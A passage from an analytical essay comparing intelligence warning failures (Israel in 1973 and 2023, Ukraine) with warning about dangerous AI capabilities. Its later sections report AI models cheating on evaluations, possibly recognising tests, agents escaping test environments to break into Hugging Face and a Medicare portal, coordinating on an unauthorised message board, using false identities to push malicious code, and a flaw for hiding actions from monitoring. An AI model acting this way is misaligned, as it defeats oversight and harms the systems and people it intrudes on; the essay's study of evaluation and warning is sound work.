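Ikani applies the grades to three other cases, including Russian hackers' interference in the 2016 American election. Ikani rates the analysis in that case a full success, because the agencies identified the intruders early, but the process a significant failure. An FBI agent phoned the Democratic Party's national committee with a warning but was put through to a general help desk, and months passed before the committee fully cooperated.

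Ikani counts the American warning about Ukraine as a success within the US government, even though it did not stop the invasion. She does not grade the other warnings in the table below, so their grades here are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Warning | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warnings of war to Netanyahu, 2023 | Moderate | Full success | Significant failure |
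| Jericho Walls and Hamas's training, 2022–2023 | Significant failure | Complete failure | Not tested |
| Ukraine: to the US government | Full success | Full success | Full success |
| Ukraine: to France and Germany | Full success | Full success | Significant failure |
| Ukraine: to the government in Kyiv | Full success | Full success | Significant failure |

The first two rows point to different remedies. A better route for reports would not have helped with the general warnings, because Netanyahu received them. It might have helped with Jericho Walls, though nobody knows what he, the defence minister or the chief of staff would have done if they had seen the plan.

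The political grades are the hardest to assign. Ikani accepts that leaders may dismiss a warning if they do so "on substance". A French official who doubted American intelligence because of Iraq would say he had done that. Netanyahu could say the same of warnings that named three possible enemies and no date. To grade leaders fairly, researchers have to establish both whether a warning was correct and why the leaders rejected it. Unlike a verdict of "failure", Ikani's method at least directs researchers to those reasons.

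### Why waiting for certainty is a mistake

By asking for detailed information, Netanyahu was demanding what military planners call unambiguous warning. Regan Copple, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, watched American officers try to define that term. They debated it for more than 90 minutes and disagreed more at the end than at the start. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, she argues that planners should stop relying on such warning.

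Like Wirtz, she thinks that clear evidence usually comes too late, if it comes at all. In 1973 Israel expected 48 hours of unmistakable warning, which it needed to call up its reserves. Egypt announced just before the war that it was sending 20,000 reservists home, to make its build-up look like another exercise. Israel began a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack.

Copple therefore wants military plans to begin from ambiguous warning, such as changes in the enemy's posture and readiness. Her advice on timing is sound, and it fits the lookout's advice that the army limit the damage because it would probably not get adequate notice. But ambiguous signs appear almost every week, and a country cannot respond fully to all of them. She shows that leaders should act before they are certain, but not how much evidence they should require for each kind of response.

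The American warning that Russia would invade Ukraine was about as clear as strategic warning ever gets, and some governments still doubted it. How ambiguous a warning seems depends partly on who receives it, so a leader who wants to wait can nearly always find something that is still unclear.

### Duties to respond, fixed in advance

Reformers reply that a government can decide beforehand what must happen when certain signs appear, so that nobody has to persuade a sceptical minister at the time. Gat describes a precedent from the early 1960s, when the Israeli army immediately raised its alert level and sent reinforcements, within the limits of its budget, whenever an enemy built up dangerous forces near the border. It did so regardless of what analysts thought the enemy intended.

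That practice would not have been enough in October 2023, because Hamas did not need to mass an army at the border for weeks. Israel would have needed duties linked to other signs, such as these:

| Sign | Duty | Possible effect in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The army obtains an enemy plan to invade | Deliver it to the chief of staff, defence minister and prime minister, who confirm receipt | All three learn of Jericho Walls in 2022 |
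| The enemy rehearses the plan | Test the defences against it | The army discovers weaknesses in the fence weeks or months before the attack |
| A warning system breaks down | Tell commanders and raise the alert level until it works | The alert begins at about 11 p.m. on 6 October |
| The enemy activates hundreds of SIM cards at once | Send reinforcements and inform the prime minister | More troops are awake and in position by dawn |

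Testing the defences looks the most valuable of the four. Hamas cut off the fence's video by using cheap drones against the cellular towers that carried it, and a realistic exercise could have exposed this weakness. Officers could have run one even if they didn't believe Hamas would ever attack. The rule about broken equipment would have cost very little. Reinforcements sent at 3 a.m. might have arrived too late to stop the first assault, although Stein thinks visible preparations might have led Hamas to postpone it.

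The army did have one such duty, a required dawn alert. Ynet's *IDF probe* reports that soldiers at the Paga outpost, near the Gaza border, completed it on 7 October. Hamas fighters entered the outpost at 6:55, less than half an hour after the rockets began, and it fell. The army had been preparing mainly for disturbances at the fence, so the troops had not trained for a large raid and lacked weapons and equipment. Eighteen soldiers died in the fighting in that area.

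Paga is a reason not to rely too heavily on a fixed duty, because the people who write the duty have a particular threat in mind. Officers who thought Hamas incapable of an invasion would have prepared for something smaller. Those writing the duty could partly avoid this by basing the response on the enemy's own plan, whatever they thought of its chances.

Frequent alerts are also a burden. Suppose, using invented figures, that the signs for a one-night alert appear once a month, that an attack comes once in ten years, and that the signs precede it 80 per cent of the time. In ten years the army orders 120 alerts and is on alert for an average of 0.8 attacks, so one alert in 150 is real. By the rule for acting, an alert is worthwhile if a real one would avert a loss more than 150 times as great as the burden of each alert. Keeping soldiers awake at their posts for a night easily passes this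 test when hundreds of lives may be at stake, but calling up the reserves every month would not. A government should therefore respond to common signs with light measures and keep burdensome ones for signs that rarely appear without an attack.

An enemy can exploit the rules too. In 2023 Hamas repeatedly approached the fence openly so that the Israelis would get used to it, and it could have set off alerts in the same way until soldiers stopped taking them seriously. An alert can also reveal a secret source, which was the concern on the last night. The army could reduce that risk by holding some alerts at random, so that the enemy could not tell which ones were based on intelligence, but this would add to the cost.

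Fixed duties to act on warnings would have changed little in Washington before the invasion of Ukraine, because leaders there already believed the warning. In Paris and Berlin, a formal warning from an ally could have obliged ministries to bring officials home and prepare for an invasion they still thought unlikely. Those steps take fairly little money or effort, and a travel rule would have kept Germany's intelligence chief out of Kyiv.

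Ukraine faced a much harder choice. A duty to call up reserves as soon as Russian forces gathered might have kept reservists away from their jobs for months, while Russia decided how long to wait. Israeli leaders had similar fears in 1973, that mobilising would damage the economy and encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. A duty to disperse aircraft and move ammunition would have been easier for Ukraine to sustain, and would have limited the damage from an invasion without requiring the government to be certain that one was coming.

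Stein's objection still applies to the people who make the rules. A government that wanted its battalions in the West Bank had little reason to adopt a rule that kept them near Gaza, and a leader who can ignore a warning can also repeal a rule. Fixed duties do make inaction easier to notice, particularly if anyone who overrides one must record why. Governments are most likely to adopt such duties soon after a disaster and relax them after years of quiet, so a body outside the government, such as a parliamentary committee, would have to check that they were still in force.

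## Warning of AI capabilities whose danger is still being defined

A government can write duties of this kind only for threats it has thought of. In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, Bar (2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, uses Zvi Lanir's 1983 distinction between situational and fundamental surprises. A situational surprise comes from a known threat that seemed improbable at that time or in those circumstances. A fundamental surprise comes from a threat the victim had never considered possible.

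Bar counts the October 1973 war as a situational surprise, because Israeli intelligence watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies more closely than anything else. He thinks the attacks of 11 September may have been a fundamental surprise, since American agencies had no instructions to look for hijackers who would use airliners as weapons. Yet Israel had imagined such an attack and rehearsed shooting down a hijacked aircraft before it reached a populated area. The same event can therefore be a fundamental surprise to one country and a situational one to another.

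The distinction also affects how fast a country recovers. An intelligence service already has sources, linguists and analysts who know the enemy after a situational surprise, but has to find them after a fundamental one, and Bar thinks extra money speeds this up only slightly. He blames the "streetlight effect", in which a service collects information about the threats it knows and takes the resulting reports as confirmation that those are the threats that matter. He proposes starting with far-fetched hypotheses and working out what signs would show that one was coming true.

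Technology can also surprise a government without any enemy planning it. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) defines such a surprise as a development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, changes a strategic field and requires a major response. Sometimes only the timing is unexpected, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had estimated. In other cases, a development surprises the government but not the experts. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in 2025 shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers were not shocked, because Chinese papers and patents had shown the progress as it happened.

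Dangerous AI capabilities do not fit neatly into either of Bar's categories. Developers have named the harms they fear most, including large cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI research that escapes human control, so none of these would be a complete surprise. But people disagree about how capable a model must be before such a harm becomes likely, so evaluators can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model has reached that level. By contrast, the Israeli analysts who argued in 1973 over whether Egypt would cross the Suez Canal would all have recognised a crossing.

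### From a harm to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. The developer compares the result with a capability threshold, a level written down in advance at which the developer says it will add safeguards or restrict the model. The table shows the six steps from a feared harm to a decision, using an imaginary cyberattack as the example.

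| Step | Example | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a harm | Criminals shut down a country's hospitals | Which harms are severe and plausible enough to test for |
| Name the capability | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software | Whether criminals lack this ability or are held back by something else |
| Write a threshold | The model can do this without an expert's help | How reliable and independent the model has to be |
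| Build a test | The model attacks copies of real systems on a closed network | How closely the copies resemble real targets |
| Elicit the model's best performance | Testers give it tools, time and good instructions | How much effort a real attacker would make |
| Decide | The developer limits who can use the model | How sure it has to be, and what waiting could cost |

A mistake at the second step can make a perfect test useless. If criminals already know how to break into hospital computers, and only fear of arrest stops them, a model that finds flaws in software adds little danger. A model that helps them hide their identity would add much more, but nobody would be testing for it.

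How reliable a model must be to be dangerous depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. If a model succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. That is alarming if failures have no consequences, but less so if the first failure alerts the defenders. But attempts are seldom fully independent. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, so repeated attempts would have helped only with the rest.

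Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its work, and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each of the main tasks. Reviewers check whether limits on the run kept the model from finishing and whether it cheated. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. A model that passes a test has the capability, but a model may fail because the testers did not find the right tools or instructions. An evaluation therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

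Testers also have to look ahead, because a developer may have a stronger model within months. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried to set an upper bound on what OpenAI's models could do over the next six months. It checked whether the model fitted the past trend, extended the trend, and compared the predicted capabilities with its threat models, which describe how an AI could cause a particular catastrophe. This gives earlier warning than testing one model at a time, as long as the trend continues.

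### A model of late detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how long tests take to reveal that AI has crossed a threshold. They place every danger on a single scale of severity and use four main variables:

- D is the true danger level of the most capable AI systems, which nobody can observe directly.
- E is the highest danger level that the tests have detected.
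- T is the threshold.
- r is the sensitivity of the tests, which can differ from one danger level to another.

A test for a danger above D always fails, because no system can yet do what the test looks for. Only tests between T and D can therefore reveal that AI has crossed the threshold. If A is the total sensitivity of the tests in that range (the area under r between T and D), then

chance of having detected the crossing = 1 − e^(−A).

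When the sensitivity is k at every level, A is k × (D − T). The estimate E then settles about 1/k below the true level.

In the paper's first example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and D rises by one unit each period. Strong tests have a sensitivity of 2 and weak tests 0.5. One period after the crossing, strong tests have an 86 per cent chance of having detected it, and weak tests 39 per cent. Among the crossings that the tests detect, the average delay is 0.5 periods with strong tests and 1.5 with weak ones.

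Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators have neglected the more severe dangers, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The table shows the chance of never detecting the crossing.

| Situation | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity at every level | Almost zero | Just under 10% |
| Sensitivity drops above level 6 | About 10% | 40% |
| Sensitivity drops above level 6, and the threshold is also above it | Over 80% | Over 80% |

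Tests that worked well for last year's dangers are of little help if the threshold lies beyond those dangers. But if all the money goes into tests for severe dangers, nobody sees AI approaching the threshold, and governments have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. They also find that starting late is expensive, because evaluators must build more tests in less time and know less about how fast the danger is growing.

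Several things could delay the detection of dangerous capabilities. Competition can leave developers less time and money for testing. A sudden jump in capability can carry AI past the levels that evaluators have prepared for, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test. Even when the tests work, people working to a deadline may explain away the first warnings as false positives, much as Israeli officers explained away the lookouts' reports.

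The figures are illustrative. Bova and colleagues examined published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but could not convert the results into sensitivities. Their model also leaves out false alarms, so in it more testing always improves warning, with no trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms.

The model also takes the threshold as given. If one evaluator set it at 5 and another at 7, they would disagree by two periods about when AI crossed it, even with perfect tests. That is four times the average delay caused by the strong tests. The single scale is also a problem. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like the degrees on a thermometer. If he is right, evaluators may be able to tell which of two models is more capable, but not how far either is from a threshold.

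### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model should complete half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

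METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first result would make Sol roughly equal to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the last is nearly seven working weeks.

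All three results come from the same test runs, so much of the disagreement is about what METR was trying to detect. Someone who fears that AI will soon do research without people should count cheating as failure, because a faked result does not advance research. But if the fear is that a model will break out of its restrictions, finding a hidden weakness in the test is a sign of the dangerous ability. Part of the uncertainty also came from the evidence. METR considers its tasks unreliable above 16 hours, so 270 hours should not be taken literally in either case, and discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

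METR did not rely on any of the three figures. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was not far ahead of other models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was a reasonable judgement, but the trend is a poor substitute for a measurement, because a warning system most needs to detect a model that departs from the trend. The benchmark scores were better evidence of whether Sol did, although they were supplied by OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing.

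It was also hard to infer Sol's intentions from its cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But METR said that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because the model could have learned to hide them. In the launch post for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a test of whether models go beyond the target they have permission to attack. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. That result could mean that Astra was better behaved or that it had recognised the test. METR thinks outsiders cannot tell which without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

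Other models cheat too. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok on a new benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. How evaluators score cheating can therefore change which model looks most capable.

Two independent reanalyses show that time horizons are much better at measuring how fast AI is improving than at establishing whether one model has passed a fixed number of hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness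 check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that changing the treatment of the human completion times behind the measure moved the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in those times could shift an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR has since extended its tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer tasks and some that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. An evaluator who thinks automated research requires this kind of judgement will put the threshold well beyond current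 models, while one who thinks coding is enough will put it much closer.

### OpenAI's cyber threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its then-unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. It paused whatever internal work on Astra did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at that level.

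If OpenAI applied the same definition on both dates, the uncertainty in August was about the evidence, and 25 days of further work resolved it. The two statements also use different standards of proof. An evaluator who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has crossed the threshold cannot rule out that it has, but would not declare that it has. At that probability, the rule for acting favours a precaution if it would avert a loss more than about 3.3 times its cost. Pausing some internal work for a few weeks can easily meet this test when the feared harm is a major cyberattack.

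Taking precautions when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out lowers the alarm threshold, which means more false alarms. Astra's later classification supports OpenAI's caution in August, but one case cannot show how often such precautions will prove necessary.

The definition of danger still matters after the declaration, because a cyber capability level describes only what a model can do. The harm also depends on how well people defend their systems and who has access to the model. Two evaluators could agree that Astra was at the Critical level but disagree about how dangerous a restricted release was.

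### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that it had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using a model.

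These judgements are compatible, because a model may save a skilled team a lot of work without helping it create a new kind of weapon. Much of the uncertainty is about definitions. The boundary depends on what counts as novel and how much help is significant, and two experts who had watched the same team use the model could disagree about both. Better evidence is also hard to get, since nobody can responsibly build a new weapon to find out whether a model helps. Testers have to use harmless substitutes and ask experts how much the results would carry over to real weapons.

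*Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's blog review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, observes that the company replaced simple definitions of its risk thresholds with more detailed ones. More detailed definitions can reduce disagreement about whether a model has crossed a threshold. But if the definition and the model both change between two reports, readers cannot easily tell which change caused a new verdict.

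A risk rating can change even when the model's capability does not. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. A capability threshold would not have revealed the gap, because the fault was in the safeguards.

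The best direct evidence on uplift comes from a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Those who could use AI models from mid-2025 did not do significantly better than those who could not. The trial measured what people achieved at the bench, which is closer to the feared harm than a model's answers to biology questions.

A trial can find "no significant uplift" even when AI does help. Suppose the researchers split the novices into two equal groups and 10 per cent would succeed at a task without AI. If AI raised this to 22 per cent, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. It could easily miss a model that doubled the number of people able to do something dangerous.

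The question in this trial was fairly clear, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the evidence, which is imprecise and already old. The result does not contradict Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5, because the trial tested novices using weaker models, while Anthropic was describing well-resourced groups using a newer one. A similar trial with current models would help, but laboratory work takes months, and developers may have replaced those models before the results are ready.

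### When AI research becomes twice as fast

Anthropic also tries to judge how much AI speeds up AI development, because capabilities might begin to grow faster than people can test them or add safeguards. In February 2026 the company rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

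By August, models scored so highly on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic estimated in its public risk report that AI had sped up research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate in the private version was less certain, with a central value just below two and the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

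METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading a second METR report, which covered progress up to October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her as saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

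According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the second report estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was about 2, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its plausible range as 1.3 to 3.

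These intervals are so wide that it makes little sense to argue over whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2. A developer can decide beforehand whether to act when the central estimate passes 2 or as soon as a factor of 2 is plausible. Under the first rule, an estimate of 1.9 means it can wait, but under the second it should have acted already.

The meaning of "twice as fast" is also unsettled. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. A threshold defined by total speed could therefore be much closer than one defined by AI's contribution. The choice of baseline period also matters, because METR thought progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate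 the later acceleration.

Employees gave far higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. The benchmark index is consistent, but it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such tests greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that models manage much shorter tasks in everyday work than benchmarks suggest. If the danger comes from faster research, these data are a closer measure of it than benchmark scores.

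Outsiders cannot examine the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from using it to go faster. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy.

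Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR's researchers saw it and, like Anthropic's own, were still very unsure how to interpret it. Some of the disagreement comes from the definition. Anthropic could reduce that part by stating in advance which period it will compare with, whether it is measuring total progress or AI's contribution, and how likely a threshold crossing must be before it acts. METR could then report a probability for that claim, and later evidence would show whether METR had been right.

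## Which arguments carry over from surprise attack to AI

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly entered computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. None of the known intrusions did serious harm, but they show how developers and governments handle warnings about AI, and so how well the arguments of Betts and the reformers apply to it.

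### Two intrusions

In July OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, according to *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an Oman Observer article by a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

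Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

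The other intrusion happened in June but took longer to become known. An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

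| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the intrusion | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 29 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator know | 9 |

The news took 92 days to reach the top of the Australian government, and OpenAI accounted for 83 of them.

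### Ambiguous evidence

Betts's argument starts from the ambiguity of evidence about an adversary. Developers can often establish what an AI agent did more easily than what its actions mean. They can record everything the agent does, whereas Israel had no such record of the Egyptian high command in 1973.

However, the record is so large that a clear signal can go unnoticed. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while reviewing billions of test and training runs. This resembles the problem Wohlstetter described, but OpenAI had the whole archive and could search it again once it knew what to look for. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza* reports that OpenAI checked hundreds of millions of records for similar intrusions into Australian government sites and found none. Anthropic also searched its records again after the Hugging Face attack.

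People who search for incidents can still miss kinds they have not imagined. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. In July another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, and the company did not detect this until late September.

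Even with a complete record, people can disagree about the future. One reader of the Hugging Face logs might see a badly designed test, and another a sign that more capable agents will ignore their limits whenever this helps them score well. The 70,000 messages are consistent with both readings, just as the Egyptian tanks were consistent with either an exercise or an invasion. Betts's premise therefore holds for forecasts about AI, but much less for the facts of an incident.

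### An opponent who hides

Some agents have behaved deceptively. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the agent used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and that the maintainer refused. METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

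A developer has powers over a model that no intelligence service has over a foreign army. It can give the model the same task thousands of times, change one detail at a time, and switch the model off. But the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere.

Developers also often test their own models, and they have commercial reasons to keep evidence private. METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. This is useful assurance about what the investigators saw, but they could not see everything in six days. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for signs of similar behaviour.

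Betts's premise about hidden evidence applies at least as well to outsiders dealing with a developer as to a developer dealing with its model. This favours the reformers, because a government can legally require a company to open its records but cannot make an enemy general show his plans.

### Rare events

Unauthorised actions by AI agents are much more common than surprise attacks. The British institute found them in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. The testers had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary products. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 4 and 14 per cent. Nobody has a comparable measured rate, with a margin of error, for warnings of war.

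Rarer behaviour takes many more runs to find. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, testers have only an 11 per cent chance of seeing it in 122 runs, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. A small test can therefore miss behaviour that would occur about 1,000 times if customers used the agent a million times.

Developers and governments can use these frequent, minor events to measure hits and false alarms, as forecasters did in the tournaments. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Hoefer expects a collection of reports to show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them.

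Such a collection cannot show how often minor failures lead to a catastrophe, since no AI catastrophe has happened. On that question, people who warn about AI are in a worse position than Grabo, who could study how earlier wars had begun.

### Credibility after false alarms

An incident without serious harm can look like a false alarm. The former CISA head says this makes the incidents of 2026 easy to dismiss. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump believes fears about AI are overblown. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

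So far, though, the incidents seem to have made warnings more credible within the industry. By September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development.

A precaution can also produce evidence that it was needed. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. General Elazar had no comparable way to show his colleagues that the alert of May 1973 had been worthwhile.

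It is harder to show that a precaution was justified when it guards against what people might do with a model. If a developer restricts a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody makes one, the restriction may have worked or may have been unnecessary. People who repeatedly call for such precautions could lose credibility, as Betts's account of 1973 would predict.

### Recipients with reasons not to listen

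Betts thought leaders' reluctance to accept warnings was the most important cause of failure. AI developers have an obvious reason to be reluctant, since delay can let a competitor get ahead.

OpenAI's decisions in September are evidence that AI companies do not always ignore warnings. It announced a pause in training hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Condon counts this as OpenAI's second halt in three months. The company then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* also reports that OpenAI postponed a new model for safety reasons, a few days after the Australian intrusion became public.

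The pause is fairly weak evidence, because it lasted about a week and OpenAI was reacting to incidents that had already happened, under heavy public pressure. The shelved release is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up something valuable in response to test results. But outsiders hear about the releases that a company holds back and seldom about the warnings that its managers overrule. A list of announced delays therefore has the same fault as Gat's list of wars, but in the opposite direction, since it may make warning look more effective than it is.

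Other decisions support Betts. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and that the Medicare intrusion did not come up, although OpenAI had known about it for weeks. Nine days later the company sent its email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told parliament that staff had treated the intrusion as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

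In these cases the developer was the source of the warning and also had a reason to delay it, because it could lose customers. An intelligence service may keep quiet to protect a secret source, as Zeira did with his telephone taps, but it does not usually have a commercial reason to do so.

### Reforms that lose their force

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. A follower of Betts would say that Anthropic made the pledge when keeping it seemed to require little sacrifice, and dropped it once the sacrifice had grown.

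A reformist would answer that a promise one company can withdraw on its own was always a weak institution. Anthropic also changed the policy openly and added regular risk reports, whereas Betts was describing reforms that fade as attention moves elsewhere. The case is good evidence that competition weakens voluntary pledges, but it is little evidence about laws that bind every competitor. If governments pass such laws and then relax them after a few quiet years, that would support Betts's premise much better.

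Practice has also improved in one case. Kwon told parliament that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and notifies those affected even before it fully understands an incident. He said these changes had allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had taken at least 29 days after finding the intrusion to give notice. Reformers predict this kind of change, and outsiders could go on measuring it. But this is a single case, reported by the company a few weeks after a scandal, when any organisation would be especially careful.

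Governments can lose capacity too. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the United States urgently needs to rebuild expertise in government. Without it, there may be no officials who understand the reports that developers send.

### Getting reports to the people who need them

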